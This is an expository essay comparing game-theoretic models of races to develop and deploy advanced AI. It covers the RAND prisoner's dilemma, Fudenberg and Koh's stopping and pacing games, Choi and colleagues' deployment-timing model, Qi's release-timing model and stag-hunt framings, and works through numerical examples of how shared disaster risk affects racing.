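*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI; it receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

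The table gives one country's expected payoff when A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. (The numbers are the author's own, put into the RAND model.)

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10: stay cautious | 60 | 30 |
| c = 10: accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| c = 30: stay cautious | 60 | 10 |
| c = 30: accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises the chance of being first from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 20, but accelerating also adds the cost c. When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When c is 30, accelerating against a cautious rival brings a net loss of 10, so two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate. The game is then a coordination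 game, in which each player does best by matching the other.

Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, however large c becomes. If the rival accelerates (the right-hand column), it has already brought the cost on both countries, so accelerating is always better by 20. Tan's cancellation effect therefore also appears in this model, but only for a country that is sure its rival will accelerate. For a country that is unsure, Ellsberg's critical risk again rises with the size of the disaster. The country is indifferent when the probability that its rival will accelerate is 1 − 20/c, which is one third for c = 30 and 80% for c = 100 (author's calculation).

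This result depends partly on the payoffs, in which Abraham and colleagues include the disaster whenever a country accelerates, even if the cautious country develops AGI first. Suppose instead that only an AGI built by an accelerating country is dangerous. Caution then lowers the chance of disaster even against an accelerating rival, from 100% to 75%. Both countries accelerate if c is below about 27, and either outcome is possible between 27 and 80. Above 80, both stay cautious whatever they expect of each other (author's calculation).

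In a second version of the model, countries can revise their choices every round until AGI arrives, and they earn some return from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each country might then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A country that accelerates first has better odds for only one round before its rival catches up. If AGI arrives with a probability of 10% per round, and the returns in the meantime are the same at either pace, restraint holds as long as c exceeds 2, compared with 20 in the one-shot game (author's calculation from the paper's condition). A large immediate profit from accelerating first would raise this threshold, and higher returns from mutual caution would lower it.

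The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues call for ways to verify commitments. They also assume that both countries judge the danger alike. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that repeated play, new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

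### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each decide how much danger to accept, unlike a country that can choose only between two speeds. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm permanently stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm's technology improves.

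Fudenberg and Koh write in a later draft that risk disappears once all firms have stopped. It is as if reaching some unknown level of technology would trigger the disaster. Firms that stop before that level can keep earning profits from what they have built.

Consider a firm that is level with its rival and expects the rival to stay where it is. If it stops, it earns its present profit π every year, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it advances a little further, it raises that profit by some proportion but risks losing the whole business. It should go on only as long as

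proportional gain in profit from its own progress > hazard rate

For instance, with a profit of 1 and a discount rate of 10%, the business is worth 10. If progress raises profit by 30% a year and the hazard rate is 20% a year, working a little longer adds value at a rate of 3 a year and loses it at a rate of 2 a year, so the firm continues. The discount rate doesn't change the comparison because it affects both sums equally.

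The date at which the inequality first fails is an upper bound on how far the technology can go in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by working backwards from a firm that is alone in the race. Once that date arrives, such a firm wants to stop, because going further no longer benefits it even if its rival stands still. Now suppose that both firms are still active. If one stops, the other sees it, finds itself alone and stops too, so either firm can end the race at once by stopping. The best outcome a firm could get by continuing is to advance alone while its rival stands still, and that is already worse than stopping, so neither firm goes past the bound.

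In an ordinary preemption game, a firm that holds back lets its rival take the lead, so each firm tries to undercut the other by moving first. In this game, the rival doesn't want the lead, because the danger of extending it outweighs the profit. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, since each firm that stops leaves one fewer in the race, until the last one prefers to stop too.

For the upper bound, a firm that follows the rule always assumes that its rival is about to stop. It therefore overestimates the profit from going on, and gives up only when even that profit is too small. For the lower bound, Fudenberg and Koh use the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so a firm with an active competitor goes at least that far.

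In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different dates before it. They cannot stop together earlier, because each would expect its rival to stop and would gain by continuing alone.

### A contest with numbers

In the paper's main example, two firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm with technology x and a rival at y earns

π = A₀e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

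Progress raises the value of the prize at the rate β and shifts market share towards the firm that makes it. The number γ measures how sharply shares respond to a lead. When the firms are level, each has half the market, and its own progress raises its profit at the rate β + γ/2. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at the rate κ, so the upper bound is

(1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

With β = 0.3, γ = 1 and κ = 0.4, a firm gains 0.3 from the bigger prize and 0.5 from market share, for a total of 0.8. An initial hazard of 0.2 reaches 0.8 after about 3.47 units of time, and an initial hazard of 0.4 reaches it after about 1.73. The table also gives the lower bound and the date at which the firms would stop if they could commit to stopping together (author's calculation from the paper's formulas).

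| Initial hazard | Best joint stop | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of disaster by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Doubling the hazard shortens the race so much that the total chance of disaster falls. Fear of the disaster clearly restrains these firms, but only late. At an initial hazard of 0.2, even the lower bound is later than the best date for the two firms. One firm's gain in market share is the other's loss, so together they gain only 0.3 from progress and would prefer to stop when the hazard reaches that level. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, in which one firm has the role of stopping first, both continue to 3.47, by which point the odds are more than three to one that the disaster has already happened.

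The size of the prize, A₀, has no effect on any of these dates, because doubling profits doubles both what the firm can gain from progress and what it can lose. In another of the paper's examples, two firms compete on quantity, and better technology cuts their costs. A larger market makes these firms stop earlier, because they already earn good margins and further savings add proportionally less. With the paper's numbers, firms in a market of size 5 stop between 0.51 and 0.59, while in a market of size 9 they would not start (author's calculation). In Tan's model, by contrast, a larger prize sets off the race.

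So far a greater danger has meant a more likely disaster, whereas Tan varies how much damage the disaster does. In *Racing to Ruin*, the disaster costs a firm all its future profits and nothing else, so its severity is fixed, but one can add a further loss K, such as the owners' own lives. A firm whose rival has stopped then continues only if the proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate multiplied by 1 + rK/π. A K as large as the value of the business has the same effect as doubling the hazard rate (author's derivation). A more severe disaster makes this firm stop earlier. The loss does not cancel out of the firm's decision, because the firm can avoid the disaster altogether by stopping.

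### If the danger remains after the race

Everything above depends on stopping to remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous once it exists, so that the hazard continues at the level it had reached when development ended. A firm that stops no longer escapes the existing hazard but only avoids adding to it. It continues as long as

proportional gain in profit > λ′/(r + λ)

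where λ is the hazard rate and λ′ is the speed at which further progress raises it.

A greater danger can therefore make a firm less likely to stop. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, the hazard is 10% a year, and a year of progress would raise it by five percentage points. The right-hand side is 0.05/0.20, or 25%, so a firm that gains 15% from a year of progress stops. If the hazard were 30 percentage points higher at every level of technology, the right-hand side would fall to 0.05/0.50, or 10%, and the same firm would carry on (author's calculation). Its future would already be so doubtful that it would have little left to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. A high hazard can still stop such a race only if it rises quickly with further progress.

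In the score contest, the change removes the upper bound. The right-hand side can never exceed κ, which is 0.4, while two firms that are level each gain 0.8 from progress (author's calculation). Whether fear can stop a race therefore depends on the technical question of where the danger comes from. Stopping helps at once if the main risk comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows, but stopping alone may not help much if the risk comes from having such systems in use.

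The other assumption that matters is that firms cannot restart once they stop. If they could, the proof would fail, because a firm that stopped could not count on its rival to stop for good. A threat to resume could keep a race going past the upper bound, or it could persuade both firms to stop well before that point.

### Pacing development to safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, both face a hazard that depends on how far the leader is above it.

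A capability above the threshold stays dangerous even during a pause. But safety keeps advancing, so a pause eventually ends the danger, which it could not do if the hazard were permanent.

Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means advancing capability only as fast as safety, which is roughly what several heads of AI companies called for in 2026. A firm's profit before a disaster is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β have new meanings in this section. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when both make progress. A disaster ends all profits, which is the only harm the firms take into account.

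The comparison between racing and pacing is simplest when both firms stand exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. For each unit of current profit, this is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If they race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. The hazard may start low and rise as the firms pull away from safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. With this number, racing is worth

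R = 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

Discounting gives the early part of the race more weight than the later part. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by about 3.2 for each unit of time the firms race, but the effective hazard is only 0.9.

Two cutoffs divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are

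(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1

The lower cutoff is the extra growth the firms get if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. It is higher because a firm that slows down suffers less from its rival's progress only if the rival slows down too. The table uses a discount rate of 3, and time is in arbitrary units (author's calculation from the paper's formulas).

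| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

In these equilibria, firms look only at the current state, which consists of capabilities and the safety threshold. Below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing fails because a firm can always guarantee itself the racing payoff. A racing firm determines how far the frontier moves, so it faces the same hazard whatever its rival does, and a slower rival only raises its payoff. A firm that can get 0.435 by racing will not accept 0.400 from pacing.

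Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, and they will if each expects the other to. But racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above the upper cutoff, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. The three regions match the three ranges of c in the altered RAND game, where a cautious country could also lower the danger on its own.

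A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. Faster progress on safety does the same, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 moves from the middle region to the region where only pacing can be sustained (author's calculation). Faster safety research here raises the speed at which both firms can advance without risk, whereas in Tan's model it brought deployment forward because it made being first more valuable.

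Safety research alone cannot guarantee that the race stops, though. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for low enough hazards, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The model also takes the speed of safety as given and assumes both firms know where the threshold lies. Real developers have to estimate the threshold, and their spending affects how fast it moves.

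Firms that start too far beyond the threshold do not return to safety under the pacing equilibrium. To return, they would have to pause, giving up growth and facing the hazard until safety catches up. If the firms are level with each other and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, they pause only when they are less than about 0.062 beyond the threshold, a gap that safety takes about 0.12 units of time to close. With a larger gap, they race for ever, even though each expects the other to follow the pacing strategy (author's calculation). An agreement to pace is therefore easier to keep if it begins early.

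### Why one firm cannot slow down alone

A firm that is level with its rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down on its own, because the rival then becomes the leader and advances the frontier. But a firm that is ahead has some influence over the hazard, and Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens if it uses that influence.

Their example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the region where racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader is at the safety threshold, and the follower is 0.1 behind and always races. For each unit of its current profit, the leader gets 0.3448 if it races too and 0.3396 if it paces until the follower catches up and then resumes racing.

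The slowdown lasts 0.2 units of time and carries no risk of disaster. The leader's own progress just offsets the damage from its rival's, so its profit stays constant, and this period adds 0.1504 to its total. The two firms are then level and race, which adds 0.1892 after discounting. If the follower had responded by pacing too, the later period would have added 0.2195, for a total of 0.370, comfortably more than racing (author's calculation). The leader loses by slowing down only because its rival does not join it. While pacing, the leader gives up growth at a rate of 1 and avoids an effective hazard of 0.9.

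Gan reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. When one of the three laboratories in Gan's model adopts the research share that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound everyone. Each laboratory picks a constant share for the whole period, so it cannot later reward rivals for restraint or punish them for a lack of it.

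### The threat of renewed racing

Firms have more ways to cooperate if they remember how they have treated each other. They might agree to pace until either one speeds up, and then to race forever. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm gets 0.400 if it keeps to the agreement and 0.345 if it speeds up, because its rival sees this and races at once.

The threat works only if the firms would carry it out. It is credible here because a firm that expects its rival to race for good does best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, the threat supports permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Above the cutoff, the threat would not be credible, but the firms can pace without it.

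The result does not depend on the exponential profits of the main model, but with other profit functions, firms have to prefer pacing to racing at every capability level they will pass through. If some future capability were profitable enough that a firm would race for it despite the risk of disaster, the firms could not sustain permanent pacing today.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, the ability to look back does not help, and permanent racing from the threshold is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. The condition on discounting is demanding. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, so the theorem does not apply at the discount rate of 3 used above (author's calculation). Permanent pacing is still impossible in that case, but the theorem does not rule out partial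 restraint.

For greater dangers, Fudenberg and Koh derive a limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with both firms at the threshold, provided that safety advances at more than half the maximum speed of development and the discount rate exceeds α. The proof uses a payoff that each firm can guarantee itself by pausing. Its rival then decides how far to go, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival's caution protects the firm that paused. Applying this argument repeatedly to earlier dates raises the guaranteed payoff. An equilibrium with too much risk would give some firm less than this payoff, so that firm would reject it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough risk rules out permanent racing.

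Cooperation between the firms does not guarantee safety, however. In the middle region, if the hazard is constant and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, both firms are better off in an equilibrium where they take turns developing dangerously than they are under pacing. Each accepts the danger of its rival's turn in return for its own. Two firms that trusted each other completely might choose this over staying at the threshold.

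### How far, how fast and when

In these games, players choose how far or how fast to develop, and there is no single date at which one player deploys and takes the prize. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that is a day's work ahead of its rival earns slightly more, and a rival that reacts at once can easily cancel that gain. But in a preemption game, a one-day lead can decide who gets the prize.

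The score contest gives some idea of what happens between these extremes. As γ rises, a small lead brings a larger share of the market, and the contest comes closer to winner-takes-all. With γ = 10 and an initial hazard of 0.2, the lower bound is about 1.0 and the upper bound about 8.2, by which point the disaster is nearly certain (author's calculation). The theorem still holds, but with bounds this far apart it gives little information about where the race ends.

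Players may still hold back in a race for a winner-takes-all prize if they cannot choose when they win it. In the repeated RAND game, AGI is a single event, and the first country to reach it gets the larger payoff. But a country that accelerates improves its odds only until the other responds. In the earlier example, restraint required the shared cost to exceed 20 times the chance that AGI arrives within one round. As the rounds become shorter, that chance goes to zero, and so does the shared cost needed to keep both countries cautious (author's derivation, with equal returns in the meantime). In Tan's model, by contrast, the player with a deployable system can take the prize whenever it likes, and its rival learns of the decision too late to respond.

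## The case that market conditions decide whether firms move too early or too late

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a shared disaster slows a race, but in their models firms always err by going too early or too far. Some other models from 2026 also allow firms to move too late. Which error occurs depends on how similar the firms' systems are, how much a firm can learn before deploying, how much of the market the first firm keeps, and how many firms compete.

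### Deploying now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms over two periods. Each firm has an AI system that is unsafe with a known probability. A firm can deploy its system in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing and decide in the second whether to deploy. A safe system always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe. A safe system keeps earning, while an unsafe one causes damage in the period it is released and is then withdrawn by the firm.

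Two firms that deploy together split the market equally. If only one deploys in the first period and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other joins. The risks of the two systems may be correlated because developers build on similar methods.

Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its owner 50, and each system has a 70% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that the first firm keeps 70% of the market and the test is perfect. A firm that deploys in the first period then expects to lose 5 in that period (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50). The test reveals as much as deployment would, so the firms together do best by waiting.

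But a firm that deploys first may gain an advantage in the second period. If both systems are safe, it will have 70% of the market instead of 50%, which is worth 20. If only one system is safe, its owner has the whole market in the second period, whoever deployed first. So the advantage of deploying first depends on the chance that both systems are safe, which rises with the correlation (author's calculation from the paper's formulas).

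| Correlation between the risks | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both systems are safe | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Gain from deploying early if the rival waits | −3.2 | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gain from deploying early if the rival does too | −0.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Equilibrium | Both wait | Both wait, or both deploy | Both deploy |

Firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when their systems are similar. Similar systems tend to succeed together, so a firm with a safe system probably has a competitor. When the correlation is 1, each firm deploys early whatever the other does, and each is 2.5 worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

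With a correlation of 0.5 there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both deploy. A firm that deploys alone bears the whole first-period loss of 5 for an advantage worth 3.9, so it prefers to wait if its rival waits. If its rival deploys, the firm prefers to deploy too, because the two then split the market and the loss. The firm bears only 2.5 and avoids a disadvantage worth 3.9. Choi and colleagues attribute this second equilibrium to the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off if both waited.

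This second equilibrium depends on the assumption that a firm with half the market pays half the damages. If an unsafe system instead cost its owner 50 whatever the owner's market share, a firm that joined its rival would lose 20 in the first period, because its expected revenue would halve but its expected damages would not. The firm would rather wait, even with a correlation of 1 (author's calculation). Sharing the loss is plausible for harms that grow with the number of users, but less so for a single catastrophic failure.

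### When each firm wants the other to go first

If the test is imperfect, a firm can also learn from its rival's deployment. When the risks are perfectly correlated, the rival's result shows whether the firm's own system is safe. The next table gives each firm's payoff in this case. The first firm still keeps 70% of the market, but an unsafe system now costs 100. This follows the paper's main analysis, which assumes that the liability equals one period's profit (author's calculation).

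| | 55% risk, test catches 95% of unsafe systems | 65% risk, test catches 70% | 75% risk, test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 19.8 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Firm deploys, rival waits | 21.5 | −5.5 | −32.5 |
| Firm waits, rival deploys | 13.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Both deploy | 17.5 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| **Equilibrium** | Both deploy | Both wait | Both wait |
| **Best for the two together** | Both wait | At least one deploys | Both wait |

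When the risk is 55%, both firms deploy too early because a rival has a fair chance of success, which would leave a firm that waited with only 30% of the market.

At 65%, the rival's system will more often fail, which does the other firm no harm and saves it from making the same mistake. The firms' combined payoff would be 5 if one deployed and only about 1.9 if both waited, but the one that deployed would lose 5.5. Each firm wants the other to go first, so neither deploys, which is the reverse of a preemption game.

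At 75%, early deployment would lose money even for the two firms together, so they are right to wait.

If the first firm keeps 70% of the market, and firms facing two equilibria settle on the one that is better for both, the possible error changes from deploying too early to deploying too little as the risk rises past about 58%. Without the assumption about equilibria, fear of missing out can still lead both firms to deploy too early at a higher risk, such as 60%. Both errors disappear above about 73%, where two early deployments lose money even in the most favourable case, that of independent risks (author's calculation). Below 50%, deploying at once is profitable in itself, and both firms do so, which doesn't conflict with their joint interest.

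These ranges show which error is possible at each level of risk, not what every pair of firms will do. If the test in the middle column caught 95% of unsafe systems, waiting would be the right choice there too. With perfectly correlated risks and a 70% share for the first firm, premature deployment is possible only if the test catches more than about 85% of unsafe systems, and too little deployment only if it catches fewer (author's calculation). A better test can therefore replace too little deployment with premature deployment, because it makes waiting more valuable for both firms but each may still be unwilling to risk coming second.

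"Too little" here means too little for the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues also show that if the damage to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm deploys early. The firms' reluctance in the middle column would then be good for society, unless the liability rule already made their joint interest match society's.

### A release date in continuous time

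In the two-period model, a firm cannot deploy just a day before its rival, and the model gives no date for the first deployment. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats the release of frontier AI systems as a preemption game in continuous time. Yijiashun Qi, of the University of Michigan, describes the preprint as preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer reviewed.

Two developers improve their systems at the same speed, with diminishing returns. The first to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. Once the first has released, the second no longer has to fear preemption. It waits until date T, when further improvement stops making up for the delay in profits. If v(t) is the value of a system released at date t and r is the discount rate, the first release comes when

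α × e^(−rt) × v(t) = (1 − α) × e^(−rT) × v(T)

This is rent equalisation, with the leader's payoff on the left and the follower's on the right. Qi illustrates it with α = 0.7, r = 0.1 and v(t) = 1 − e^(−t). The first release then comes at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), when the system has reached 32% of its maximum quality. The best date for society is 2.64, when it would have reached 93%.

A developer with no rival would wait until 2.40, even though it would also ignore the harm to society. Rivalry therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 (author's calculation from Qi's formulas). But the parameters are illustrative, and Qi did not fit them to data.

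The harm from a premature release falls on society and does not enter either developer's payoff. If that harm doubled, the best release date for society would move from 2.64 to 2.78, but the first release would stay at 0.38 (author's calculation). The first mover's date does not change in Tan's model either, but there the players suffer the disaster themselves.

Qi claims that both developers release at 0.38, which conflicts with the paper's first lemma. If both released then, each would get 0.153, but one that waited until 2.40 would get 0.215 (author's calculation). The condition instead implies one early release and one late one, so Qi's prediction that rival releases cluster in time does not follow from the model.

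### The number of rivals

Qi also finds that the first release comes earlier when there are more developers. With the same parameters, it comes at 0.38 for two developers, 0.17 for three and 0.11 for four (author's calculation). This follows from the assumption that the leader keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has, so extra developers only split the remaining 30% more ways. If extra developers reduced the leader's share in the same proportion as each follower's, the date would not change.

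The idea that more rivals increase the danger is older. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. The model is static, so each team chooses its safety level once and does not choose when to act. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

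Suppose that teams know each other's capabilities and that the most capable team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning this way gives the second team a payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses complete safety if that is within this limit, and otherwise chooses Δ/e (author's derivation).

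More teams usually mean a smaller lead, and so less safety. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and enmity (e) is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The chance also depends on how much teams differ in skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that when capabilities vary more widely, a team is likely to sacrifice a smaller proportion of its score for a given level of safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster falls to 23% with two teams and 45% with five (author's calculation). *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and that information about other teams also increases it.

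A worse disaster makes the teams in this model more careful. If the gap between winning and disaster doubles, enmity matters half as much relative to that gap, and the leader can choose twice as much safety (author's derivation). The second team can win only by making a disaster more likely, so the shared loss still affects its decision.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model a choice between speed and safety, but their firms divide limited resources between the two. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

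Beyond a critical market size, the danger is so great that reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same thing happens in Tan's suicide region, but here the number of firms determines whether they are in that region.

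Tan's payoffs show how a race can continue even when leading has a negative expected payoff. Suppose the prize is 5, deployment costs 1, each player loses 10 in a disaster, and the follower gets no share of the prize. If the chance of safety is 80%, leading has an expected payoff of 1. If additional rivals lead firms to neglect safety and the chance drops to 60%, the payoff from leading falls to −2, but following yields −4, so firms keep racing (author's calculation).

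Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe also depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, according to UChicago Harris, additional resources can make AGI safer because developers spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in such a market. In the model, if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals slow down too.

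The effect of more rivals also depends on how much computing power and hazard each one adds. In Gan's model, each additional laboratory has its own computing power rather than a share of a fixed pool. The race takes 27.7 months with two laboratories, 18 with three and 14.6 with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not change the total hazard at a given research share. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed hazard, each can do less research as the number of rivals grows, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's calibrated cases, which cover one to five laboratories.

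### Similar systems and a shared disaster

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm loses nothing when its rival's system fails. One can add a shared loss K, which each firm suffers once if anyone deploys an unsafe system in the first period. In the first example, where the test is perfect, a firm whose rival waits can avoid the shared loss by waiting too, so early deployment becomes less attractive by 0.7K. If the rival deploys, waiting avoids the loss only when the firm's own system is unsafe and the rival's is safe.

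When the correlation is 1, the firm's own system is never the only unsafe one, so the firm gains 3.5 by deploying if its rival does, however large K is, as Tan's cancellation effect would suggest. But once K exceeds about 1.4, waiting is better if the rival waits, so there is a second equilibrium in which neither deploys. When the correlation is 0.5, the firm's own system is the only unsafe one in 10.5% of cases. The shared loss then counts against deploying even if the rival deploys, and once K exceeds about 13, waiting is the only equilibrium (author's derivation). Increasing the size of the disaster therefore does more to prevent the race when the firms' systems differ.

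Learning from a rival also carries over to continuous time, where it would make following more valuable and so delay the first move, as a larger second prize does. Tan's model leaves out this learning because the follower receives a fixed share of the prize and has no later decision to make. But much of the benefit in Choi and colleagues' model comes from watching a rival fail and avoiding the same mistake, which the follower can do only if it survives the failure. If a failure would destroy both firms, the follower can learn only from the leader's success.

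## What each player gets if nobody moves

The shared loss cancels between leading and following, but not between leading and joint waiting, because in Tan's model nobody runs the risk until somebody deploys. Tan gives no value for joint waiting and leaves the pricing of the option to wait to future research. (Calculations without a named source are the author's own, made from Tan's payoffs.)

### How sure a player must be of its rival

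We set each player's payoff to zero if both wait. If the prize is 2, deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 0.8, each player loses 10 in a disaster and the follower gets no share of the prize, then leading is worth −1.4 and following −2. A player therefore does better by deploying if it is sure its rival will deploy, and by waiting if it is sure its rival will wait.

Most players will be unsure whether their rival is about to deploy. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys now. Waiting is worth −2q on average and deploying is worth −1.4, so deploying is better only if q exceeds 0.7. If the disaster means a loss of 100 instead of 10, waiting is worth −20q and deploying −19.4, so q has to exceed 0.97.

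With W for the value of joint waiting, the general formula is

belief threshold = (W − L)/(W − F) = 1 − (L − F)/(W − F)

This is Ellsberg's critical risk with deployment in place of attack. In the second form, D drops out of L − F, but W − F still contains the whole expected loss, so the threshold rises with D.

The formula assumes that a player that deploys gets the leader's payoff even if its rival deploys at the same moment. If chance decides which of them leads, and only the leader bears the cost, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If both bear the full cost and split the prize, each gets −2.2. That is worse than following, so no belief about the rival would justify deploying.

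### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think that nobody can stop an AI race often call it a prisoner's dilemma. An online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that this is the wrong game. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who points out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a dangerous AGI is the same as "firing" it. A state that stops therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

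In the essay's model, two sides are equally likely to win. The winner of a safe race gains as much as the loser loses, a loss of control harms both, and nothing changes if neither side builds. Against a rival that has stopped, building pays only if the risk of losing control is below

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from doom)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold risk is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that risk, and above it a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both sides prefer stopping together to racing together. Abraham and colleagues' model is also a stag hunt when the harm from catastrophe is high.

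Tan's thresholds separate these games. The table assumes a cost of 1, a 0.8 chance of safety, and a leader chosen at random if both players try to deploy.

| Prize if D = 10 | Prize if D = 20 | Ranking of payoffs | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Below 1.25 | Following beats leading | Neither player wants to deploy |
| 1.25 to 3.75 | 1.25 to 6.25 | Waiting beats leading, leading beats following | Stag hunt |
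| 3.75 to 6.25 | 6.25 to 11.25 | Leading beats waiting, waiting beats a race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 6.25 | Above 11.25 | A race beats waiting for ever | Both players want somebody to deploy |

The suicide region and the stag hunt cover the same range of prizes. Tan's proof that the region widens with D and the essay's argument that a worse doom turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt therefore describe the same mathematical result. Tan concludes that players will deploy at a loss over a wider range of prizes, while the essay concludes that they have no need to deploy in that range. Tan defends the first conclusion by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is "the default", which amounts to assuming that q is close to one.

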